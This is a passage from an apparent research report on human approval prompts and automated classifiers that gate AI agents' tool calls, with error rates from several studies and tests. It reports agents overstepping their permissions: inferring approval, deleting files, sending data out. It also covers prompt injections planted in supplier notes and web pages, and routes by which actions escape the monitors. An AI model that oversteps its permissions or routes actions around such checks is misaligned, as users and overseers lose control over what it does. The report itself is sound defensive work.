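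The first problem is the most serious because the user had chosen a setting that was supposed to let them decide. Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers could stop this behaviour only by blocking the tool. Anthropic's documentation describes automatic approval as a separate Auto mode, so the product may have changed since the trials. OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent. These were hands-on trials of closed products, and they don't show how often the problems occur.

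Academic designs rely much less on asking the user during the run. Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions, and only three depend on it. Most of the others try to spare the user that work. Six let people write rules in ordinary language, and five predict the rules from the request and its context. Eleven express their rules in a formal language that software can check. Twelve enforce the rules without leaving the decision to a language model.

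None of the 21 proposals combines little work for the user, formal rules and predictable enforcement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, whereas most of the commercial products do. Two of the proposals learn from the user's answers but give the user no way to undo this learning. If such a system inferred from one approved email that the colleague may always receive quotes, the analyst could not correct it.

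### When asking is worth the cost

A simple calculation can help decide whether a type of call deserves a person's time. Let p be the chance that the call is harmful, d the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful call, L the loss if it goes ahead, and c the cost of one review. Without a gate, the expected loss is pL. With a gate, the firm pays for the review and still suffers the harmful calls that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L. Asking is cheaper when

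p × d × L > c

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates the cost of a review by multiplying the time it takes by the reviewer's hourly rate. At $60 an hour, a 20-second review costs $0.33. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 to 39 seconds, depending on how much the screen showed.

Suppose that one call in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001) and that the reviewer stops 13.6 per cent of harmful calls (d = 0.136). These numbers are illustrative, and a firm would have to estimate its own. If a harmful call would lose $10,000, asking saves $1.36 on average, which is more than the $0.33 it costs, so the harness should ask. If the loss would be $1,000, asking saves only $0.14, so the harness should not ask. The break-even loss is about $2,450.

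The result depends heavily on d. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar threshold, but its model has no term for reviewer mistakes. With d at 1, the $1,000 call would be worth reviewing, since asking would save $1.00. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes the errors that remain after review. Its rule is the same as the one above if review only removes errors, but it notes that reviewers can also introduce new ones.

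For an approval gate, the new errors are wrong refusals. If the reviewer refuses a harmless call with probability f, and each such refusal costs W in delay and repeated work, the condition becomes

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × W

If the reviewer wrongly refuses one harmless call in ten, and each wrong refusal costs $5, the total cost of asking for approval rises from $0.33 to $0.83.

| Loss if the call is harmful | Average saving from asking | Ask, counting review time only? | Ask, counting wrong refusals too? |
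|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1.36 | Yes | Yes |
| $5,000 | $0.68 | Yes | No |
| $1,000 | $0.14 | No | No |

The table shows only whether a review is worth its cost. A call marked "no" can still be unsafe, and a review may not be enough protection for a call marked "yes". The $10,000 call, for example, has an expected loss of $10.00 without a gate and $8.64 with one, before the cost of the review. A fixed rule that makes the call impossible would eliminate the entire expected loss. The loss should also include harm to other people, such as the suppliers whose prices the agent discloses, even if the firm would never have to pay for it.

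The chance of stopping a harmful call depends on the kind of harm as well as on the reviewer. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that calls should be prioritised for review by what a reviewer can do about an error, as well as by its likelihood, its impact and the effort needed to check it. The analyst can easily recognise a stranger's address in a send_email request but will find it much harder to notice a false energy figure in the same email. The gate will do little to stop that second error unless the request also shows where the figure came from.

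The value of d also falls as requests multiply, because people give each one less attention. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Each further request lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. When the system asked about every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about only 64 per cent of actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, even though some of them ran without review. Turan assumed the decline instead of measuring it in people, and chose mostly difficult cases, so only the direction of the result is informative.

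An extra request therefore has a cost that the simple test leaves out. Suppose the analyst already reviews ten calls a day, each with a possible loss of $10,000 and the same one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. Their combined expected loss is $100. If an eleventh request lowers d from 0.136 to 0.130, it adds $0.60 to the expected loss from the other ten, on top of $0.33 for the review. An eleventh call with a possible loss of $5,000 would pass the simple test, but requesting approval for it would save $0.65 in expected loss and cost $0.93.

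## How well people judge the requests they are asked to approve

An approval gate is worth having only if the reviewer stops enough of the harmful calls. The earlier cost calculation assumed that the reviewer stops 13.6 per cent of them, based on an experiment with a coding agent. Most measurements of approval come from coding agents, whose users are usually asked to approve shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A research agent may instead ask to send an email to a colleague, which is much easier to read, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well someone would supervise a research agent.

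### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested auto mode, its software reviewer for Claude Code, on the same commands.

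The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent) and the software stopped 937 (89.0 per cent). Anthropic reports that the software blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the software allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Software blocked | Software allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
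| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A gate that required both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, only 0.6 percentage points more than the software alone. A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but the testers did worse on the commands that the software missed. They refused 6 of those 116 (5.2 per cent), compared with 14.6 per cent of the commands that the software caught.

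Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The software's rate didn't change. Fatigue may well explain the testers' drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 or more prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why more than four in five testers who saw a dangerous command early in the session approved it.

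The testers had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. Some may have correctly assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer with a live database might read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it did not report the share of harmless commands that the testers or the software refused in this experiment. That share matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. The data cover only Claude Code, although in October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps.

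Among the customer sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3 per cent) than in auto mode (2.4 per cent). This supports the experiment's result, but it is weaker evidence because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who keep manual approval may be doing riskier work.

Despite these results, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The advice is consistent with the experiment, which measured how people respond to a prompt that interrupts other work. Someone who deliberately checks a single important change may do much better.

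### What a high approval rate shows

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer more approval requests. According to Anthropic, it appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The usual evidence is the approval rate. In Anthropic's earlier figures, users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the rate was 97 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive, because most requests are probably harmless. Let h be the share of requests that deserve refusal, d the chance that the reviewer refuses one of these, and f the chance that the reviewer refuses a harmless one. The approval rate is then

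1 − h × d − (1 − h) × f

Suppose that 3 per cent of requests deserve refusal. A perfect reviewer (d = 1, f = 0) approves 97 per cent of requests and stops every harmful call. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 3 per cent of requests at random (d = f = 0.03) also approves 97 per cent, but stops only 3 per cent of the harmful calls. Telling the two reviewers apart requires requests that are known to be harmful, which is why Anthropic had to plant some. A firm could test its own reviewers the same way, by occasionally sending them a fake request to email the quotes to a stranger, which the harness would never execute.

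Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, and it does show that they don't approve everything. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A safe plan may still not be what the user wanted, whereas a single command is often just the next step in a plan the user has accepted. The gap therefore probably reflects users having more reasons to reject plans, as well as paying them more attention.

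The steps people take to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The approval rate leaves out actions these users let run without a prompt, so it is a poor measure of overall oversight.

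Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for mistakes instead of judging each step. Anthropic warns that this only works if the user is attentive and technical enough to notice the mistakes. This approach also suits coding better than research, because few people will watch an agent read web pages for half an hour.

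### Requests that hide the effect

Even an attentive reviewer can't judge an effect that the request doesn't show. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their file access. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.) Harm was confirmed in 158 reports, another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing damage.

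User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run actions without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, so six involved both problems. Most reports had more than one cause. The model contributed to 168 and the harness to 218.

These numbers don't show how often approval fails, because people report an agent that deleted their files but hardly anyone reports a prompt that worked. The cases are more useful for showing what the requests left out. In one, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project. The approval prompt displayed a line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched it. It also included an option to stop future prompts for the editing command. It didn't state that the command would change one word in one file. A short command can be just as hard to judge,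 because approving a setup script authorises whatever the script contains.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* gives figures for different kinds of request. The data come from Alex Wauters's browser game, in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats.

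| Kind of threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as deleting every file | 11.7% |
| A lasting change to the computer, such as a new scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

The harmful command that players approved most often, 64.7 per cent of the time, ran the project's own analysis script. This sounds routine, but the script sent data to an outside server, and the game displayed the script's contents in the agent's log just above the prompt. Players approved the game's three commands of this type 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 28.4 per cent for other attacks that send data out or run unknown code. They also refused many harmless commands. For example, 45 per cent of players blocked the deletion of old build files, a routine task for programmers.

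Wauters points out that this was a game, not an academic study. According to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, about 34 per cent of the commands were threats, far more than in ordinary work, and each run lasted only a minute. Players missed more threats towards the end of a run, but they may have been hurrying to beat the clock. The absolute rates therefore mean little, but it is plausible that people catch threats that look dangerous more easily than those hidden behind a familiar name.

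A research agent can produce the same problem with an attachment, such as a file called summary.pdf that contains the full quotes.

### Standing rules that return the decision

People who tire of being asked could decide in advance which actions to allow. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background, and so were closer to the users of research agents than programmers are. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions involving email, travel, purchases and personal data. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

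The study compared three arrangements. In the first, 34 people allowed or refused every action. In the second, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to 44 people. In the third, 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

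| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and referral by a model was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, but the gap with per-action approval was 25.0 points without them.

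The rules were weak because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133. The "allow" rules let another 15 run automatically, so a person had approved nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

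These participants also approved the same actions more readily than people who had to approve everything:

| Overreach action | Approved when asked about every action | Approved under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 31 of 31 |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 | 15 of 31 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 17 of 23 |
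| All seven actions | 40.3% | 66.8% |

Selection could explain part of the difference, since the strictest participants chose "never" and so didn't see a request, but it can't explain the lounge pass. Only four of the 35 participants had a spending rule other than "ask". Even if all four would have refused the pass, 54 per cent of the group would have bought it, compared with 32 per cent of those who approved every action. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the serious risks, but this is a guess, because Yan didn't collect participants' reasons. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so that feeling is a poor measure of protection.

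Participants had some reason to choose "ask" over "never". Three of the four categories contained both necessary actions and overreach, so "never" could have blocked something useful. The private-information category contained only overreach, but participants couldn't have known that, and 23 of 35 chose "ask" for it. However, they didn't reliably act on their earlier intentions. In 56 cases, a participant had an "ask" rule for something they had said before the task that the assistant should never do. They approved 24 of these requests.

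Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never". The freezer policy uses "ask" for send_email, so how well that rule protects the firm depends on how carefully the analyst reads the email.

### Why people caught more in Yan's study

Yan's participants stopped 59.6 per cent of overreach when they had to approve every action, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Fatigue explains only part of the gap, because the testers stopped 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The two studies also differ in several other ways.

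| | Yan | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 7 of 18 | 1 per session |
| Length of session | 18 requests | More than 50 for some testers |
| Content of the request | A plain description with the amount, recipient or data | A command |
| The person's job | To supervise the assistant | To take part in a coding study |
| What made a request bad | The user hadn't asked for it | The command was clearly dangerous |

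How often bad requests appear probably matters a great deal. People who see an unwanted action every minute have a reason to keep reading, but after approving 40 harmless commands, people expect the next one to be harmless too. Hossain and colleagues also expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. None of these studies varied only the frequency, so how much of the gap it explains is unknown.

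Yan's requests were also easier to judge. Anyone can tell that they didn't ask for travel insurance, but recognising a dangerous command takes some technical knowledge. However, Yan's definition of failure includes some approvals that the user might not regret. Most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport, for example. Excluding that action raises the blocking rate for people who approved everything from 59.6 to about 68 per cent.

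Asking people less often did not by itself improve their judgement. Participants who received ten requests, seven of which were overreach, blocked slightly less of the overreach than those who received 18. The numbers are small and both sessions were short, so fewer requests might still help over a working day.

In the freezer request, the analyst can read the recipient's address as easily as Yan's participants could read the price of a lounge pass. But almost every email the analyst sees will be harmless, just as almost every command Anthropic's testers saw was harmless.

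### Harmless steps that complete a forbidden sequence

A reviewer can catch some violations from the call alone, such as an email to the wrong person. Hossain and colleagues call these local violations. The reviewer can catch a cumulative violation only by connecting the call with earlier steps.

The earlier example of the auditor who was to receive only summary totals is a cumulative violation, set off by a hidden instruction in a supplier's note. Here is the sequence, with each call first judged alone and then with a record of where the data came from:

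| Call | Judged alone | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Open the invoices | The task requires it | The run now contains raw invoice rows |
| Read the supplier's note | Ordinary reading | The run now contains text from an outsider |
| Write report.csv | A working file that stays inside the run | The file contains raw rows that the agent selected |
| Send report.csv to the auditor | A permitted tool and an approved recipient | The auditor would receive the raw rows |

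Even a careful person might approve the last call without knowing what the file contains. They also had no reason to object when the agent wrote the file, because raw rows in a private working file harm nobody.

In the invoice case, the record must include both the file's origins and what the agent did with the raw rows, because a file of totals would also derive from those rows. The agent selected rows and did not add them up.

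Hossain and colleagues built an approval interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, on such a record. It shows the user's restriction verbatim, next to the exact tool, file and recipient. Above the decision buttons is a statement that the file was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor, with links to the supporting log entries. The statement doesn't call the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

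### What the extra information achieved

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger against three other interfaces. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each interface. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. Some violations were local and others cumulative.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Correct answers about the request |
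|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% |
| The same, with the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The ledger and the full log contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of arranging those facts around the consequence. Reviewers approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals with the ledger to 3.8 points more. The ledger may therefore be no better than the log at stopping harmful requests, although reviewers decided about five seconds faster with it.

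The ledger also didn't help with the hardest cases, in which a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these harmful requests with either interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account for such cases.

Better information also led reviewers to refuse more harmless requests, 14.2 per cent with the ledger compared with 8.3 per cent with the plain prompt. That increase is worth accepting when half of the requests are harmful, but not when harm is rare. If one request in a thousand were harmful and the rates stayed the same, the ledger would cause about 190 extra wrong refusals for each additional harmful request it stopped. The rates would probably change, because people who rarely see a harmful request would refuse fewer requests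 of both kinds. Still, the calculation is a reason to reserve such detailed screens for calls that could do serious damage.

The volunteers saw only accurate statements of a request's consequence, but a real system has to work out that consequence itself. In a separate test without people, the software raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, catching 95.0 per cent of the local ones and 86.2 per cent of the cumulative ones. If it misses a violation, the reviewer may trust a confidently worded summary that leaves out the problem. Hossain and colleagues want a further study that deliberately shows people wrong or incomplete summaries to test whether they notice.

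### What a request should show

The exact recipient and text are a necessary start, but for the freezer email the analyst also needs to know what sending it would do. The request could contain these elements:

- **The instruction:** "Email a one-page summary to Kim in purchasing", as the analyst typed it.
- **The call:** Kim's full address and the complete text, with any attachment open for reading.
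- **The effect:** "Kim will receive prices from two confidential quotes. You can't recall this email."
- **The evidence:** links to the quotes and web pages behind the recommendation.
- **The gaps:** "The agent has no record of where the warranty figure came from."

Like the recipient and text, the effect and the gaps should come from the harness's own records, not from the model. Hossain and colleagues also stress that the request must show gaps in the evidence explicitly. An analyst who sees that the warranty figure has no known source can check it or delete it. If the request omits this information, the analyst will probably assume the figure is fine.

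The request should also be in language its reader understands. Anthropic decided against relying on approval of shell commands in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because a typical user can't be expected to judge them. It argues that when a decision requires expertise the user lacks, an administrator should set a fixed limit instead. For example, the analyst should not have to approve the freezer agent's code for drawing a chart if the code runs in a closed sandbox.

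### How many requests to send

No experiment has found a safe number of requests. Anthropic's testers performed worst after 50 or more prompts, but they already performed poorly near the start, so staying below 50 would not make approval reliable. The main reason to send fewer requests is that each one takes time to read properly. The median decision with the ledger took 33.2 seconds, and at that rate thirty requests would take about 17 minutes.

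The number of approval requests falls most when rules settle decisions without asking the user. Yan suggests that before a user chooses an "ask" rule, the interface should show which actions the rule would send back for approval and estimate how often that would happen. After several approvals for the same recipient, the system could propose a rule for that recipient alone and keep asking about new ones. This would suit an analyst who sends the same colleague a summary every week, provided the rule also limits what the email may contain.

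The harness can also let reversible changes go ahead and have the user review them together later. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts or discards them. It interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, which cannot be undone. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the ordinary arrangement (99 per cent) and asked the user less.

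A person reviewing changes in a batch may accept a long list without reading it. Batch review also comes too late to stop an email that has already gone out. For actions that can be undone but that the user might want to stop, Yan suggests a short countdown before the agent proceeds.

The freezer run needs only one approval request, for the final email, but a firm should count requests by reviewer rather than by run. If one manager approves the emails from 60 such comparisons a day, the sixtieth may get no more attention than the late prompts in Anthropic's experiment. Sending each request to the analyst who ordered the comparison would be better, because that analyst will see only one or two a day and knows who should receive the email.

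## Software that reviews actions in place of a person

At a classifier gate, a language model reviews proposed tool calls in place of a person. Unlike a manager who approves emails from 60 comparisons a day, the model doesn't get tired. The harness holds each call, gives the model some context, and executes or refuses the call based on the model's answer. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, but its published error rates are mostly for shell commands, not web research.

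### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic, each call goes through these steps:

1. **Apply fixed rules.** The user's own rules come first, except those broad enough to allow any code. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files, run without review. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
2. **Run a quick filter.** Everything else, including web fetches and calls to outside services, goes to the classifier. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
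3. **Reconsider what the filter flagged.** The classifier gets the same material again but now reasons before it answers. It checks the call against the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user asked for.
4. **Keep some refusals absolute.** Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.
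5. **Return the refusal to the agent.** The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, not a way around the block.
6. **Bring back the person.** After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the run has no user to ask, it ends.
7. **Scan the result.** When a call returns text, a separate probe checks it for attempts to hijack the agent. If it finds one, it adds a warning but still passes the text on.

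Customers can edit three parts of the classifier's instructions: which systems count as trusted, what to block and which exceptions to make. By default it trusts only the project the agent is working in. A firm that used such a classifier to review the freezer agent's actions would need to list its own mail domain as trusted, or the classifier might treat the email to the colleague as a leak.

The gate also has to cover delegated work. When one agent instructs another, the second agent's classifier receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so any task looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before handing it over, while the user's real request is still available for comparison. It checks the second agent's actions again when the work comes back, in case that agent was hijacked by something it read.

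### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary because it could contain a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had already agreed to a deletion. It also removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions. If a web page leads the agent to send passwords to an unknown site, the classifier can refuse the call without reading the page, because the user never asked the agent to send them.

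Anthropic also tested giving the classifier other inputs. It caught less overreach when it saw the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

The disadvantage is that the classifier's input doesn't show where the agent got a detail. If the analyst writes only "email it to Kim", the agent might take the address from the firm's directory or from a supplier's quote that gives a false one. The classifier would receive the same kind of call in both cases. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts from more reliable sources, such as whether the destination of a code upload is public.

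According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the automated reviewer for Codex does receive tool results, along with the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer could therefore trace Kim's address to the quote, but it could also receive an instruction hidden there. The Trajectory Labs injection test compared the two products, but they differ in too many other ways for the test to show which choice of reviewer inputs is safer.

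### The published error rates

Anthropic measured auto mode on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

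The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but roughly triples the misses, which is a sensible trade-off for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls. A research agent that sends one email per run could use the stricter filter alone and refer whatever it flags to a person. If the filter's 8.5 per cent false-alarm rate carried over to emails, the analyst would get about one needless question every twelve runs.

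Even a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent can make most refusals mistaken. If ten in 10,000 calls were harmful, the classifier would stop about eight of them and also block about 40 harmless calls, so roughly five in six refusals would be wrong. This is why a refusal leads the agent to look for another approach instead of ending the run.

The 17 per cent miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent, so the true miss rate for such actions could be half the published figure or nearly double it. The interval for the false alarm rate is narrower, at 0.3 to 0.5 per cent.

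Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Those cases may also be harder for software to catch.

The classifier interpreted vague requests such as "clean up" too broadly, and it sometimes treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for a new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

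### Outside attacks and real sessions

Anthropic then worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week exercise. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared some that had succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting.

Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The new version's miss rate on the unseen attacks alone may be slightly higher, at about 8 per cent if the old version missed 12 per cent of them too (half of 12, plus 2 per cent of the other 88).

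In the comparison of flagged customer sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, meant a score of at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10. There was a gap between the two modes at every severity level.

But users had chosen their own mode, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Anthropic also doesn't state how many sessions were in each group.

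The flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose the safety system flags a session because the agent attempted something dangerous, and auto mode then blocks the attempt. That session enters the sample as one without harm, which lowers auto mode's percentage of harmful sessions even if harm is as common in its sessions overall. The rate of harm among all sessions would settle the question, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

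### Why another test found 81 per cent

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on their benchmark, AmPermBench, which contains 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to an agent that manages software systems. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves open which items the agent may change, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. Across 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of those that exceeded the user's authorisation (95 per cent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4).

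Part of the problem was that the classifier never received 36.8 per cent of the actions, because auto mode lets edits inside the project run without review. An agent can sometimes achieve the same result through either a reviewed or an unreviewed kind of action, so a gate on only one of them won't reliably prevent it. Even among the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones.

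Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17 per cent to a different workload and don't consider the two results contradictory. Auto mode's published miss rates rise as the harm becomes harder to recognise from the call:

| Test set | What made the action wrong | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic leaks | It sent sensitive data to an outsider | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the changes | An attacker had designed it to do harm | 7% |
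| Commands shown to 1,053 testers | It was clearly dangerous | 11% |
| Anthropic's 52 real actions | It went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| AmPermBench | It went beyond a limit the user had left unclear | 81% |

A miss rate is an average over whatever cases the testers included. If a share *a* of harmful actions is ambiguous, the overall rate is

a × (miss rate for ambiguous actions) + (1 − a) × (miss rate for clear ones)

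Suppose the classifier misses 70 per cent of ambiguous harmful actions and 7 per cent of clear ones. Its overall miss rate is then 17 per cent if about 16 per cent of harmful actions are ambiguous, and 70 per cent if all are. These numbers are only illustrative, because they come from different tests and Anthropic has changed the classifier since Ji and colleagues tested it in spring 2026.

How the analyst words the request can therefore affect the miss rate. "Email a one-page summary to Kim in purchasing" specifies an action and a recipient that the classifier can compare with each call. With "Get whatever is missing from the suppliers", the classifier has to infer whether the agent may show one supplier another's quote.

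### Effects that the call doesn't show

Some actions look harmless however they are worded because the harm is in a file they use. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool also destroys a file. Each task is paired with another that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command can't tell the two apart, so it tends to block both or neither.

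Caper runs an agent's command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses, the system restores the earlier state. In Claude Code, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, it reduced the share that ended in harm from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent. An agent with no approval step caused harm in 19.7 per cent of the SABER tasks, though it ran in different software.

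Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier for auto mode, so these figures are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's own classifier. The method also works only for effects that the system can contain. A harness can't send an email as a test and then take it back, but it can open summary.pdf before the email is sent and show the reviewer that the file includes the full quotes.

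### From coding agents to general assistants

Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for most subscribers in August 2026. From version 2.1.283, it is the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. Anthropic's published test results for auto mode cover only Claude Code.

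OpenAI's reviewer in Codex also covers more than code, including requests to use connected apps and open new websites when these would otherwise need a person's approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its work at OpenAI with 10,000 agent actions. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Only three of those refusals led the agent to stop and ask the user.

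In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3 per cent of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3 per cent of actions caused by prompt injections in three attack categories. The second figure fell to 90.2 per cent when deletions and data tampering were included, although the researchers thought many of the extra misses weren't serious. Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of real requests at OpenAI, but this is weak evidence of safety because most of them were probably harmless.

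Auto-review stops the agent's current turn after it refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed. A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too. This limits the damage from a hasty override better than a "don't ask again" button does.

### What carries over to research

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, tested auto mode outside coding, on 97 banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. They didn't wait for an agent to misbehave. They generated calls that each task didn't need and recorded whether each defence would allow them. The score weights each unnecessary call by its possible harm:

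leakage = total weight of the unnecessary calls allowed ÷ total weight of all unnecessary calls offered

A harmless extra read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible payment or message to someone else has a weight of 27. Here are the results for auto mode, two systems that apply formal policies and a simple list of permitted tools:

| Defence | Leakage | Attacks it would have allowed |
|---|---|---|
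| List of tool names | 35.5% | 99 of 609 |
| Auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 |

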